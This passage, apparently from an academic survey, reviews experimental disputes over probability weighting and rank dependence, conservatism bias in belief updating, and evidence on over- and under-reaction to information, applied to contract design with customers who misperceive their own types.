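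Abdellaoui and colleagues replied that the participants were using shortcuts. Each participant answered 980 questions, mostly choices between two nearly identical gambles, for a chance of winning a few more dollars. Both gambles in a pair had the same X in the leftmost column. Someone who learns to ignore that column will show no rank dependence, whatever their weighting curve. Bernheim and Sprenger had anticipated this problem and ran a smaller experiment in which the gambles had no prize in common. They again found no effect of rank. Abdellaoui and colleagues considered this version even more complicated and just as likely to encourage shortcuts.

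They also cited earlier experiments that had tried to prevent shortcuts and did find rank dependence. In 1997, Weber and Kirsner asked people to price gambles instead of choosing between them. In 2007, Diecidue, Wakker and Zeelenberg used pictures, filler questions and larger differences between prizes. Their results only partly supported rank dependence, however, because weights sometimes changed when ranks had not. As for a dislike of many outcomes, Abdellaoui and colleagues found seven studies in which people preferred gambles with more outcomes and only two in which they avoided them.

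Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, responded with seven new versions of the test, run on 697 participants. They displayed the odds visually and had each participant practise by drawing from the distribution 18 times. In six versions, participants made only nine decisions. Some versions multiplied the prizes by 4 or 16, and all included pairs of gambles without a common prize. They also let X fall below both other prizes, since critics had argued that rank matters most for the worst outcome. Pooled over all versions, the acceptable cuts were $4.47, $4.34 and $4.39 when X was the worst, middle and best prize, respectively. Bernheim and colleagues add that fatigue or boredom should also have suppressed ordinary weighting, but did not.

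This answers the complaints about fatigue and comprehension well, but the complaint about stakes less well. *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence* (Wakker, 2023) objects that people need large differences between the options to choose carefully, however large the prizes are. Five of the seven new versions kept the $5 difference, including three that multiplied the prizes. Only one version combined real payments with a larger difference, of $20, and in that version the cut did change with rank, by about two standard errors. *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)* (Wakker, 2024) continues the dispute over this result, which Bernheim and Sprenger accuse Wakker of cherry-picking.

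Even if this result were reliable, it would not support the inverse-S curve much. The cut was smaller when the middle-sized prize became the best, whereas an inverse-S curve predicts a larger one. A pessimist's convex curve would fit the result better. One such result among seven versions could also be due to chance, and nothing similar appeared in a version with an $80 difference but hypothetical payments.

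The two sides disagree more about what to conclude from the facts than about the facts themselves. Wakker lists 59 reported violations of prospect theory and accepts that splitting an outcome can change its total weight. He defends rank dependence mainly because the alternative has absurd implications for gambles with many outcomes, and because no better theory is available for applied work. The dispute matters little for a customer who buys a tow bar, because she faces a single uncertain gain. Both theories give π = w(θ) if she treats the payment as a sure cost and weights only the chance of the gain. The dispute matters more for a contract with several possible payoffs, because a designer who uses rank dependence to set the middle payments relies on the part of the theory with the weakest support.

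### The dispute over riskless "mirrors"

Oprea tested whether the weighting pattern appears even without risk. Participants saw 100 boxes, for example 10 containing $25 and 90 empty. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the "mirror" version, they would receive the average of all 100 boxes, which is $2.50 for certain. A person may reasonably value the lottery at more or less than $2.50, depending on their attitude to risk, but valuing the mirror at anything other than $2.50 just loses money.

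The 184 participants in the main experiment nevertheless valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries. The fourfold pattern was on average 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Participants who made larger errors on mirrors also showed a stronger pattern in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Among university students with five times the stakes, the pattern was weaker in both tasks, and 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Oprea concluded that most apparent probability weighting arises because complicated objects are hard to value, so people use rough shortcuts.

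Banki and colleagues traced the result to participants who had misunderstood the task. Before the experiment, each participant answered four multiple-choice questions about how lotteries paid and four about mirrors, and 75% made at least one mistake. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Uri Simonsohn, one of Banki's co-authors, gives further evidence of confusion in a post on the blog Data Colada. About 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

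Careless answers can produce an inverse-S curve on their own. Suppose four in five participants value every gamble at its average payoff and the rest pick a number at random between $0 and $25. Their mean valuation of a 10% chance of $25 is then 0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $4.50, an apparent weight of 0.18. For a 90% chance, the same calculation gives $20.50, a weight of 0.82. The average closely resembles the standard curve even though no participant weights probabilities. This problem applies to any study that averages certainty equivalents, including those with ordinary lotteries.

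Oprea's main defence in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* (Oprea, 2025) is that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among participants who made no mistakes on the comprehension questions, mean valuations of mirrors still deviate from the correct values in every task, and about three quarters of the individual errors are in the direction prospect theory predicts. Errors on mirrors and lotteries also remain correlated. Oprea adds that the questions were meant to teach: participants could try again until they were right, and the rate of mistakes about mirrors fell by more than half over the four questions. Participants who made more mistakes also showed a stronger pattern in both lotteries and mirrors, which would be odd if their only problem were mistaking mirrors for lotteries.

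The last point is evidence against one specific kind of confusion, but it is also what we would expect from general carelessness. Carelessness could also explain the mean errors, since most of the answer scale lies on the prospect-theory side of the correct value, and the correlation, since a careless person is likely to be careless in both tasks. Oprea accepts that carelessness may be the mechanism and regards it as an example of the shortcuts he had in mind, while Simonsohn calls it measurement error. Incoherent answers were much rarer in earlier studies, which suggests that carelessness was less common in them than in Oprea's experiment.

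Choices between two options avoid the problem, because someone who answers at random will pick each option half the time. Simonsohn reports that George Wu ran such an experiment in 2025. People took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones with lotteries, but not with mirrors. But only about half of the participants took the 10% lottery, a weaker taste for long shots than the standard curve implies.

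Wakker (2025) raises a different objection in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*. He accepts that people can show the pattern without risk but thinks this supports probability weighting. Kahneman and Tversky never claimed the pattern was rational. In 1979 they wrote that it must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences", and they attributed it to general features of perception, such as how people judge brightness or temperature. Wakker also blames some of the disagreement on the word "preference". Oprea uses it to mean what would truly be best by a person's own standards, while economists usually mean whatever the person's choices reveal. In the economists' sense, a mistake people make reliably is still a preference, and a weighting curve still describes it.

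For *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran new experiments with more than 4,000 participants in total. They tested the common-ratio effect, from which Prelec derived his formula, and people's reluctance to take small gambles. In some treatments they emphasised that the riskless tasks involved no risk, and they checked whether participants understood each task. Both patterns were strong in risky choices but much weaker in riskless ones when participants were not confused. This counts against the claim that the patterns are mostly errors. It doesn't establish that they reflect considered preferences, because the researchers also found that comprehension checks miss a substantial share of plainly mistaken choices.

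### What a contract theorist can assume

For stated probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, an inverse-S curve describes the typical person reasonably well. Nearer 0 or 1, the weight depends heavily on the choice of formula. A one-in-a-million chance has a weight of 0.0002 on Tversky and Kahneman's curve, 0.002 on Gonzalez and Wu's, and 0.004 on the Prelec curve. If a contract is profitable only because customers greatly overweight a tiny chance, the profit may change twentyfold depending on the formula.

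The size of the distortion is also uncertain, and careless answers probably inflate it. Estimates from median answers are safer than those from means, since a minority of random answers moves a median less. A theorist could reasonably check whether a result holds for all levels of distortion from almost none up to that of the curves in the table.

Differences between people matter even if each person follows a fixed curve. Suppose that true types are evenly spread, that 80% of customers follow the Prelec curve, and that the other 20% do not distort at all. Among customers with a perceived type of 0.18, those who distort have a true type of 0.10 and the others have a true type of 0.18. The content of the perception, e(0.18), is about 0.114, compared with 0.10 if everyone distorted. A seller who cannot tell the two groups apart therefore faces a random perception rule, although each customer's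 rule is deterministic.

A harder problem is that experimenters usually tell people the odds, whereas the buyer in a screening contract must judge for herself how likely she is to buy a caravan. If she relies on a few past experiences, she may underrate a rare need instead of overweighting it. The deductible study is closer to her situation, since households also had to judge their own risk, and it found overweighting. But it covers only small chances of a loss, so it is not evidence for the other half of the curve, where a customer with an 85% chance of needing the tow bar refuses to buy it.

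## Conservatism bias and how it differs from probability weighting

Before a customer can weight her chance of buying a caravan, she has to estimate it. She might start from what is normal for people like her and then revise it using what she knows about herself. If she has conservatism bias, she revises her estimate in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule requires. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, defined the bias as too small a difference between a person's probability before the evidence (the prior) and after it (the posterior).

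The standard example of conservatism bias comes from the psychologist Ward Edwards, whose 1968 essay *Conservatism in human information processing* (online edition, 2013) describes people as "conservative processors of fallible information". One bag of poker chips is 70% red and 30% blue, and another is 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets eight red and four blue. When asked how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red bag, most people say about 70% or 80%, according to *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018).

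The correct answer is 97%. Each red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag as from the other, and each blue chip is 3/7 times as likely. Four of the reds therefore cancel the four blues, and the remaining four make the sample (7/3)⁴, or about 29.6, times as likely to come from the mostly red bag. Since the bags were equally likely at the start, the odds are 29.6 to 1, a probability of 29.6/30.6. A single red chip would justify an answer of 70%, so someone who answers 70% after all twelve draws has used about a quarter of the evidence.

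Part of the difficulty is that only the surplus of red chips matters, so 51 reds in 100 draws are exactly as informative as 2 reds in 2 draws. Hardly anyone finds this intuitive.

### Two formulas for believing too little

The figure of 29.6 is a likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is the signal strength. Logarithms are convenient because Bayes' rule then becomes addition: the log of the new odds is the log of the old odds plus the signal strength. In 1980 the economist David Grether put a coefficient on each term. If μ is the prior probability, S the signal strength and π the resulting belief, his rule is

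ln[π/(1 − π)] = c·S + d·ln[μ/(1 − μ)].

Bayes' rule has c = d = 1. In the version of conservatism that Phillips and Edwards proposed, c is below 1 and d = 1, so the person underweights the evidence but gives the prior its full weight. With two equally likely bags, the last term is zero. An answer of 75% then implies c = ln 3/ln 29.6 = 0.32, while answers of 70% and 80% imply 0.25 and 0.41.

A low c describes an answer but doesn't explain it. Benjamin uses the word "conservatism" only for one explanation, that people find it hard to combine several pieces of information and so give the new ones too little weight. A different mistake can produce the same answer. The chance of drawing eight reds and four blues is 23% from the mostly red bag and 0.8% from the other. Someone who thought the second figure was 8% could apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still conclude that the chance of having the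 mostly red bag is 74%. Such a mistake can't explain under-reaction to a single chip, though, because people are unlikely to doubt that a bag with 70% red chips gives a red chip 70% of the time.

The other common formula is a plain average,

π = αθ + (1 − α)μ,

where θ is the answer that Bayes' rule gives and α is the weight on it. (This α has nothing to do with the one in Prelec's weighting curve.) An answer of 75% in the bookbag problem implies α = 0.53. Although the two formulas can agree on that answer, they disagree about stronger evidence. If the sample had been 40 reds and 20 blues, a person with c = 0.32 would be more than 99% sure of the mostly red bag. A person with α = 0.53 would be only 77% sure, and no single sample, however large, could make her surer.

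In a contract, μ is the average type and θ is the type that a buyer would perceive if she used her information correctly. θ can differ from her true value because some caution is correct. The buyer from the first section knows only which half of the range she is in, so if she is in the upper half she should perceive 3/4, even if the car is really worth 0.95 to her. If she is also conservative, with α = 1/2, she perceives 5/8, but the content of that perception, e(5/8), is still 3/4. In general e(π) = μ + (π − μ)/α, so buyers who think they are above average are further above it than they realise, and those who think they are below average are further below it. The errors cancel across all buyers, but the perception rule is biased at every π except μ.

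### Axioms behind the average

The linear rule follows from a restriction on choices. *Conservative Updating* (Kovach, 2021) starts from the two axioms that together give Bayes' rule for an expected-utility maximiser. Dynamic consistency requires people to carry out their own contingent plans. If someone would rather switch from g to f if A happens, she must prefer f to g once she learns that A has happened. Consequentialism requires her, after learning A, to ignore what the options would have paid if A had been false.

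Kovach's example is a person who favours coal power but concedes that alternative energy would be better if climate change is occurring. When she learns that it is, dynamic consistency requires her to switch to alternative energy, but a conservative person may stick with coal. It would be absurd, however, for the news to turn her towards coal if she had favoured alternative energy all along. Kovach's axiom, Dynamic Conservatism, forbids only this reversal. If she prefers f to g beforehand, and would also choose f over g in the event of A, then she must prefer f to g after learning A.

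For a person who maximises expected utility both before and after the news, this axiom holds exactly when her new belief is a weighted average of the prior and the Bayesian posterior. If her new belief lay off the line between those two, she would rank some pair of options one way under both the prior and the Bayesian posterior, but the other way under her new belief. The axiom rules this out.

The axiom allows α to differ from one piece of news to another. Kovach needs a further condition, Weak Consequentialism, to make α constant. Oddly, the rule lets a person give some probability to outcomes that the news has excluded. If someone with α = 1/2 learns that a die has landed on an even number, she still gives a three half its original probability, or 1/12, and would pay for a bet on it. Weak Consequentialism requires that her willingness to bet on an excluded outcome not depend on which news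 excluded it.

Betting on the three makes more sense if she doubts the report. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) derives the same kind of average for a person who puts a probability τ on the signal coming from the source as described, and 1 − τ on its coming from somewhere else. She is conservative in every case only if the other source is uninformative. The weight on the Bayesian posterior is then

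τσ(s) / [τσ(s) + (1 − τ)ρ(s)],

where σ(s) and ρ(s) are the overall chances of seeing the signal s from the described source and from the other one. This formula is itself an application of Bayes' rule, so the person makes a mistake only if her distrust is unwarranted. Distrust seems hard to justify when an experimenter draws chips in front of her, and quite sensible when a salesman describes a car.

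In *Non-Bayesian updating*, Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2008) derive the linear rule differently. They model a person who knows she will be tempted to keep her old view when the evidence arrives. Resisting takes effort, so she acts on a compromise between the old view and the Bayesian one. This can show in her choices, because she may prefer to have some of her later options removed in advance. Kovach's axioms don't require this self-knowledge, so they better fit a buyer who never doubts her perceived type.

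### All at once or one piece at a time

A Bayesian reaches the same belief whether she receives two independent signals together or separately. Under the linear rule, the two beliefs can differ, as they do when the prior is 1/2, each signal has a likelihood ratio of 4, and α = 1/2.

- Together, the signals have a likelihood ratio of 16. The Bayesian answer is 16/17, or 0.94, and averaging it with 1/2 gives 0.72.
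- Separately, the first signal should move the belief to 0.80 but moves it only to 0.65. Starting from 0.65, the second should move it to 0.88, and the average of 0.65 and 0.88 is 0.77.

The gap arises because the original prior gets half the weight when the signals come together but, in effect, less when they come separately. The order of the signals also matters. Signals with likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4 should cancel, but the person ends at 0.48 if the first comes before the second and at 0.52 if it comes after. A seller could make his product seem better to such customers by releasing good news in instalments.

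Grether's rule avoids the problem if d = 1. With c = 1/2, each signal multiplies the odds by √4 = 2, so two separate signals bring them to 4. The pooled signal also brings them to √16 = 4, so the belief is 0.80 either way. But if d is also 1/2, the person discounts the first signal again when it becomes part of the prior for the second, and she ends at 0.74 instead of 0.80.

The way signals are grouped seems to affect people's beliefs. Benjamin describes an experiment by Carlo Kraemer and Martin Weber (2004) in which people who saw five signals as a single sample formed slightly different beliefs than when the same five were split into two samples. In an experiment by Suzanne Shu and George Wu (2003), people who saw ten signals one at a time reported different beliefs from those who saw them in twos or fives. The log-odds rule with a constant c and d = 1 is therefore too simple, but this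 doesn't matter for a contract where the buyer forms her perception once from a fixed body of evidence.

Repetition also lets beliefs pass the linear rule's ceiling. With α = 1/2 and an even prior, a single sample of any size cannot take the belief above 0.75, but the same evidence in small pieces can. Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2010), in *Non-Bayesian Learning*, prove that someone who applies the rule repeatedly will eventually forecast accurately if she gives the truth some probability at the outset, and if α stays above some positive minimum and does not depend on the latest signal.

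### Neighbouring biases

Base-rate neglect is the bias that people most often treat as the opposite of conservatism. In Grether's rule, it means that d is below 1, so the person gives the prior too little weight. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's cab problem illustrates the difference. In a city where 85% of cabs are blue and 15% are green, a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that a cab was green. The chance that it was green is 41%. Someone who ignores the base rate says 80%, the most common answer in one study that Benjamin cites. A conservative with c = 0.32 would say 22%, because she updates too little from the 15% base rate.

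The same person can still have both biases, since c and d are separate numbers. Someone with both at 1/2 would say 46% in the cab problem, which is close to the right answer. But she would badly underrate the evidence in the bookbag problem, where the prior is even and d therefore has no effect.

Base-rate neglect, unlike conservatism, can also move a belief in the wrong direction. In an experiment by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky (1992), participants started with a 90% chance that one hypothesis was true and then saw weak evidence in its favour, 6 successes in 10 draws. The evidence should have raised their belief to 95%, but the median answer was 70%. Someone with conservatism bias would have ended up between 90% and 95%.

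With confirmation bias, how much a person under-reacts depends on what the evidence supports. In an example of Kovach's, a person thinks state R has probability 5/8. One signal should raise this to 4/5, and another should lower it to 1/3. If she puts a weight of 0.2 on her prior after the signal that supports R and 0.6 after the other, her belief in R will be 0.77 or 0.51, so she still favours R whichever signal she sees. She is conservative in both cases, but the asymmetry has consequences that ordinary conservatism lacks. Epstein and colleagues construct a case in which a person whose weight depends on the latest signal never over-reacts, yet may become convinced of something false.

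Anchoring pulls an answer towards a number the person has just encountered, even an irrelevant one. It could be a cause of conservatism if people anchor on the 50% in the bookbag problem. An experimenter could distinguish the two by first asking whether the chance is above or below 90%. The question contains no evidence about the bag, so it should affect an anchored answer but not one that is conservative for another reason.

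As Benjamin complains, "overconfidence" covers at least two errors. One is excessive certainty. The conservative in the bookbag problem makes the opposite error, because she is 75% sure when she should be 97% sure. The other is too favorable a view of oneself, which conservatism can preserve but doesn't create. For example, a worker who believes she has an 80% chance of succeeding at a project might receive news that should cut it to 20%. With c = 0.32, she still thinks her chance is 62%.

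### The same curve at a different stage

Conservatism and probability weighting can be impossible to distinguish from purchases alone. With an even prior, the signal strength is just the log-odds of the correct belief θ, so Grether's rule with d = 1 becomes

ln[π/(1 − π)] = c·ln[θ/(1 − θ)].

This is the log-odds weighting curve with slope γ = c and height δ = 1. If both slopes are 0.44, a conservative whose evidence justifies a belief of 0.9 perceives 0.72, and a person who weights probabilities gives a known probability of 0.9 a weight of 0.72. In Balzer and Young's model, two such buyers therefore choose the same option from any menu.

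For other priors, conservatism adds the term (1 − c)·ln[μ/(1 − μ)] to the right-hand side, so the curve crosses the diagonal at θ = μ. A suitable choice of δ in the weighting curve has the same effect. The median curve that Gonzalez and Wu estimated, with a slope of 0.44 and a height of 0.77, matches the perceptions of a conservative with a prior of 39%.

But conservatism affects how a person forms a belief, while weighting, as Benjamin notes, affects how she uses it. As with other false beliefs, the simplest test for conservatism is to ask the person what probability she believes. After the bookbag draws, a conservative person will say there is a 75% chance that the bag is the mostly red one. A person who only weights probabilities will say 97% but, with a slope of 0.44, will pay 82 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the bag is mostly red.

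Conservatism is also harder to defend as a preference than probability weighting is. Unless she had good reason to distrust the evidence, a conservative customer is wrong about the facts by her own standards, so her true type remains θ.

If a researcher can observe only choices, the best test is to keep the correct belief fixed and vary how people arrive at it. The table shows three ways to reach a correct belief of 0.9, with a slope of 0.44 for both errors and δ = 1.

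| Prior | Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Correct belief | Conservative's belief | Weight given to the correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 (no news) | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 81 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.72 |

Probability weighting depends only on the posterior probability, so a person who weights probabilities pays the same for a bet in every row. A conservative person's price also depends on her prior.

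For rare needs, the two errors can have opposite signs. Suppose one customer in ten buys a caravan, and one customer's circumstances should raise her estimate to 20%. If she is conservative, she perceives 14% and refuses a tow bar at a price of 0.15. If she instead infers the 20% correctly but misweights it, she gives it a weight of 0.35 and would buy at more than twice that price. So a seller who knows only that his customers' perceptions are "too flat" can't tell whether these customers overrate or underrate what he is selling.

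Griffin and Tversky's experiment included problems with different priors but the same correct belief. Participants gave different answers to these problems, so no fixed curve from correct beliefs to stated ones can explain the results. A general reluctance to express near-certainty would also produce such a curve, so Benjamin rules it out as the only bias. But the answers were less extreme when the priors were more extreme, which base-rate neglect would produce and conservatism alone would not.

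One person can also make both errors. Someone who concludes that there is a 75% chance the bag is the mostly red one, and weights that belief with a slope of 0.44, will pay only 62 cents for the $1 bet. An experimenter who took 62% to be her belief would estimate c at 0.14 instead of 0.32, and would attribute to conservatism an error that came partly from weighting.

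## Experimental evidence on under-reaction and over-reaction to information

Psychologists first found conservatism in experiments with bags of poker chips, and most of the evidence for it still comes from similar tasks. Other experiments have found conditions in which people make the opposite error and revise their beliefs too much. Anyone who assumes conservatism in a contract therefore also assumes something about the evidence customers have seen.

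### Experiments with chips and coins

In the bookbag experiments that Phillips and Edwards reported in 1966, students were usually conservative. They were less conservative when the bags were closer to half red and half blue, which made each chip less informative. Neither the prior nor the number of chips changed the size of the bias.

Phillips and Edwards also compared students who earned nothing for accuracy with students paid under a logarithmic, quadratic or linear scheme. The first two schemes pay most, on average, to someone who reports her honest belief. The linear scheme pays in proportion to the probability she gave to the correct bag, so someone who is 70% sure does best by answering 100%. Payment made the students' answers more alike and helped them learn during the session, but they remained conservative. In a third experiment, students who answered in odds came closer to Bayes'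 rule than those who answered in probabilities, so the measured bias depends partly on the answer scale.

The results of similar experiments over half a century mostly agree. In his meta-analysis, Benjamin finds that people give too little weight to signals and to their priors, so c and d in Grether's rule are both below 1. The evidence for under-reaction was more one-sided than he had expected, even for small samples.

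Griffin and Tversky (1992) found an exception within the same kind of task. They told participants that a coin landed on one side 60% of the time, without saying which side, and then showed them the results of some spins. Five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 spins both justify a belief of 88% that the coin favours heads, because each sample has five more heads than tails. The median answer was about 92% for the five spins and about 60% for the 33. Griffin and Tversky concluded that people attend to how lopsided a sample is, which they called the strength of the evidence, and neglect its size, which they called its weight. People therefore over-react to small, lopsided samples and under-react to large, nearly balanced ones. (Their "strength" is only one part of signal strength as defined earlier, which also depends on sample size.)

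### Uncertain signal strength

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) offers a more general explanation. It starts from the observation that people often know which way a piece of news should move their beliefs, but not how far. For example, praise from a manager makes promotion more likely, but few workers could say by how much.

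In their model, a person sees the direction of a signal perfectly but forms an estimate of its strength that is noisy, though right on average. She knows the estimate is noisy, so she adjusts it towards the strength she would expect of such signals in general. As a result, she overestimates the strength of weak signals and underestimates that of strong ones. In the extreme case, where she has no idea how strong a signal is, she reacts to every signal by the same intermediate amount. Unlike conservatism, which pulls her reaction towards zero, this adjustment pulls it towards a typical reaction.

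Augenblick and colleagues prove that under mild conditions there is exactly one strength at which over-reaction turns into under-reaction. If true strengths and estimation errors both follow log-normal distributions, the average perceived strength has a simple formula:

perceived strength = k·S^β.

The exponent β is the share of the variation in her estimates (measured in logs) that comes from real differences in strength. It is 1 when there is no noise and falls towards 0 as the noise grows. The crossover is at S = k^(1/(1 − β)).

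Testing this required weaker signals than earlier experiments had used. Benjamin's survey includes 500 treatment blocks from 21 papers with two possible states and symmetric signals, but when participants saw only one signal, it was right at least 60% of the time. In the new experiment, 500 people each saw one card at a time from one of two equally likely decks and judged which deck it came from. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards to make the arithmetic awkward. The likelihood ratio of a card ranged from 1.02, which is almost no evidence, to about 20.

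Participants treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. The estimates were k = 0.88 and β = 0.76, which put the crossover from over-reaction to under-reaction at a signal strength of 0.58. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, or a signal that is right 64% of the time. The results for the stronger signals match earlier experiments. A dislike of answering "50%" cannot explain the over-reaction, because 96% of participants gave that answer when a card carried no information.

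The estimate translates directly into a perception rule. If θ is the correct belief and μ the prior, the strength of the evidence is the distance between their log-odds, and the perceived type is given by

ln[π/(1 − π)] = ln[μ/(1 − μ)] ± k·S^β,

with a plus sign for good news and a minus sign for bad. The table shows the rule for an even prior. Its last two columns give the values of c and α that the conservatism formulas would need to produce the same perception.

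| Correct belief θ | Perceived type π | c needed | α needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.519 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 0.55 | 0.565 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.60 | 0.609 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 0.64 | 0.641 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.685 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.80 | 0.756 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.832 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.881 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

This curve crosses the diagonal at 0.36, 0.50 and 0.64, whereas a conservative's curve crosses it only at the prior. This curve is also steepest next to the prior, where conservatism would flatten it. Two customers whose correct beliefs are 0.49 and 0.51 perceive about 0.48 and 0.52, so their perceived beliefs are further apart than their correct ones.

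The over-reaction is small in absolute terms, though. Even where people give the evidence twice the weight they should, the evidence is so weak that the perceived type is never more than about 1.5 percentage points too extreme, whereas the under-reaction at 0.90 is nearly 7 points. A seller who posts a price would hardly notice the over-reaction, but it could matter if many customers have types near that price.

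With a prior of 10%, as for the tow bar, the crossover is at about 17%. A customer whose circumstances should raise her estimate to 12% perceives 12.6%, while one who should reach 50% perceives only 36%. A follow-up with another 500 people gives some support for applying the curve to uneven priors. The prior was 1/4, 1/3 or 1/2, and the pattern persisted, with an even flatter response (β = 0.61) and a crossover at 68% accuracy. In the first experiment, people also reacted less to several cards than to a single card of the same total strength. The twelve chips of the bookbag problem therefore produce more conservatism than the table suggests.

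### Basketball, betting and share options

Drawing cards from a deck of 1,665 is an abstract task, much like a maths exam, so Augenblick and colleagues ran another experiment with 500 basketball fans. The fans estimated a team's chance of winning after a made or missed shot, and the researchers compared their estimates with those of a calculator built from past games. A first-quarter basket is weak evidence of who will win, much weaker than a basket near the end. The fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter shots less than two thirds of it.

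The fans were less sensitive to strength than the card players, with β = 0.41. Their crossover also came at a much lower likelihood ratio, about 1.2 instead of 1.8. This makes sense if people adjust towards what is typical in a setting, since single shots are usually weak evidence. But the theory does not explain how people come to regard a certain strength as typical, so a contract theorist cannot simply apply the 64% figure to car buyers.

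In real markets nobody knows the correct belief, so the test has to be indirect. Let p be today's belief and p′ tomorrow's. A Bayesian's beliefs don't drift in a predictable direction, so the average of p′ is p, and the average squared change (p′ − p)² equals the average of p′² minus p². Uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p), falls by the same amount on average. A belief that goes from 50% to 53% and back has moved without reducing uncertainty. If this happens often, people are overestimating how much the news means.

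The researchers applied the test to more than 5 million bets on about 260,000 sporting events, and to S&P 500 options from 1996 to 2018. In both markets, implied beliefs moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was weak, and too little near the end, when news was strong. The switch from over-reaction to under-reaction came around the end of the third quarter in the basketball bets, close to where it came for the fans, and about ten trading days before expiry in the options.

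The market evidence is a weaker test of the mechanism than the experiments are, because prices reflect traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs, and because base-rate neglect can also make beliefs move too much. It is useful mainly for showing that the pattern also occurs outside low-stakes experiments.

### Cognitive uncertainty

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, traced both probability weighting and conservatism to people's doubt about their own reasoning, which they call cognitive uncertainty. After participants priced a lottery or stated a belief, the researchers asked them how sure they were that their answer was close to the best one. People who reported more of this doubt had flatter probability weights and revised their beliefs less. They also gave more compressed answers in surveys about inflation and the stock market.

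In Enke and Graeber's explanation, an unsure person mixes the answer she worked out with a default answer she would give without thinking about the problem. With two possible outcomes, the default is about 50%. Someone who puts a weight of 0.8 on her own calculation then treats a 10% chance as 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.18, which is the weight the Prelec curve gave it. In a bookbag problem with an even prior, the same mixing is the linear conservatism rule with α = 0.8.

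The experiments also varied both parts of this explanation. Making the probabilities harder to work out made people more uncertain and their answers even less sensitive to the probabilities. Dividing the same problem into ten possible outcomes instead of two lowered the default, and people's answers fell with it. A fixed weighting curve can't easily explain this result, because it doesn't depend on the number of outcomes.

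It matters for a contract whether conservative customers lean towards 50% or towards the average type. If they lean towards the average type, their errors cancel out across customers. But if only one customer in ten buys a caravan and everyone leans towards 50%, most customers overestimate their chance of buying one, and the errors don't cancel.

The theory does not predict over-reaction to weak signals, because a person who leans towards an even prior always reacts too little. Augenblick and colleagues attribute the difference to whether people are sure of a signal's direction. People who are sure of it have no reason to lean towards not reacting. Their follow-up card experiment included Enke and Graeber's question, and participants who were less sure seemed less sensitive to signal strength, but the estimate was only 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual significance threshold.

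### More states, more features and a different question

Bookbag problems usually have two possible bags. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) finds that adding a third changes under-reaction to over-reaction for most participants, whatever the mix of colours. Both the share of participants who over-react and the size of their over-reaction keep growing as the number of bags rises to eleven.

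Their explanation combines noisy reasoning with limited attention. People can't keep many possibilities in mind, so they focus on the ones the evidence brings to mind most readily. After a red ball, they think of the bag with the most red balls. Suppose an investor holds one of five equally likely assets, whose chances of a price rise are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. When the price rises, the probability that she has the best asset should go from 20% to 28%, and her expected chance of another rise from 50% to 54%. If she instead gives the best asset a probability of 40% and scales the others down in proportion, her expected chance of another rise is 57%. With only two assets, there are no middling possibilities to overlook, and noisy reasoning has a larger effect than limited attention.

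The same model predicts more over-reaction when news is surprising. Ba and colleagues confirmed this even with two bags. When one bag was more likely from the start, participants over-reacted to a ball that favored the other bag and under-reacted to one that confirmed their expectations. Some even revised their beliefs in the wrong direction after confirming evidence, which is impossible under either conservatism formula.

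These results affect how to model the two examples used so far. Whether a customer will buy a caravan has two possible answers, as in the original bookbag problem, while the value she places on a car can take many levels. A buyer who notices that the engine runs smoothly may think of the best cars she knows and forget the many decent ones that also have smooth engines. Her perceived type would then be too far from the average rather than too close.

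Over-reaction can occur in simple tasks too. *Fooling Yourself* (2026), an experiment on how narratives shape beliefs, found that participants over-reacted to informative signals in every treatment, including one with an ordinary urn.

The strength of a signal can depend on several features, such as a sample's size and how lopsided it is. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) models people who pay too little attention to these features and fall back on what past experience suggests. If they are insensitive to only one feature, they over-react to weak signals and under-react to strong ones, as in the card experiments. If they are insensitive to several, this pattern can break down, because neglecting one feature may make them too sensitive to another.

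In Griffin and Tversky's coin-spinning task, someone who treats every sample as if it had ten spins counts the evidence in any sample of five twice. She therefore over-reacts to both a weak result, such as three heads, and a strong one, such as five. If she sees fifty spins, she under-reacts, using only a fifth of the evidence however lopsided the result. Her error depends on the number of spins, so no single crossover in signal strength between over-reaction and under-reaction could describe her.

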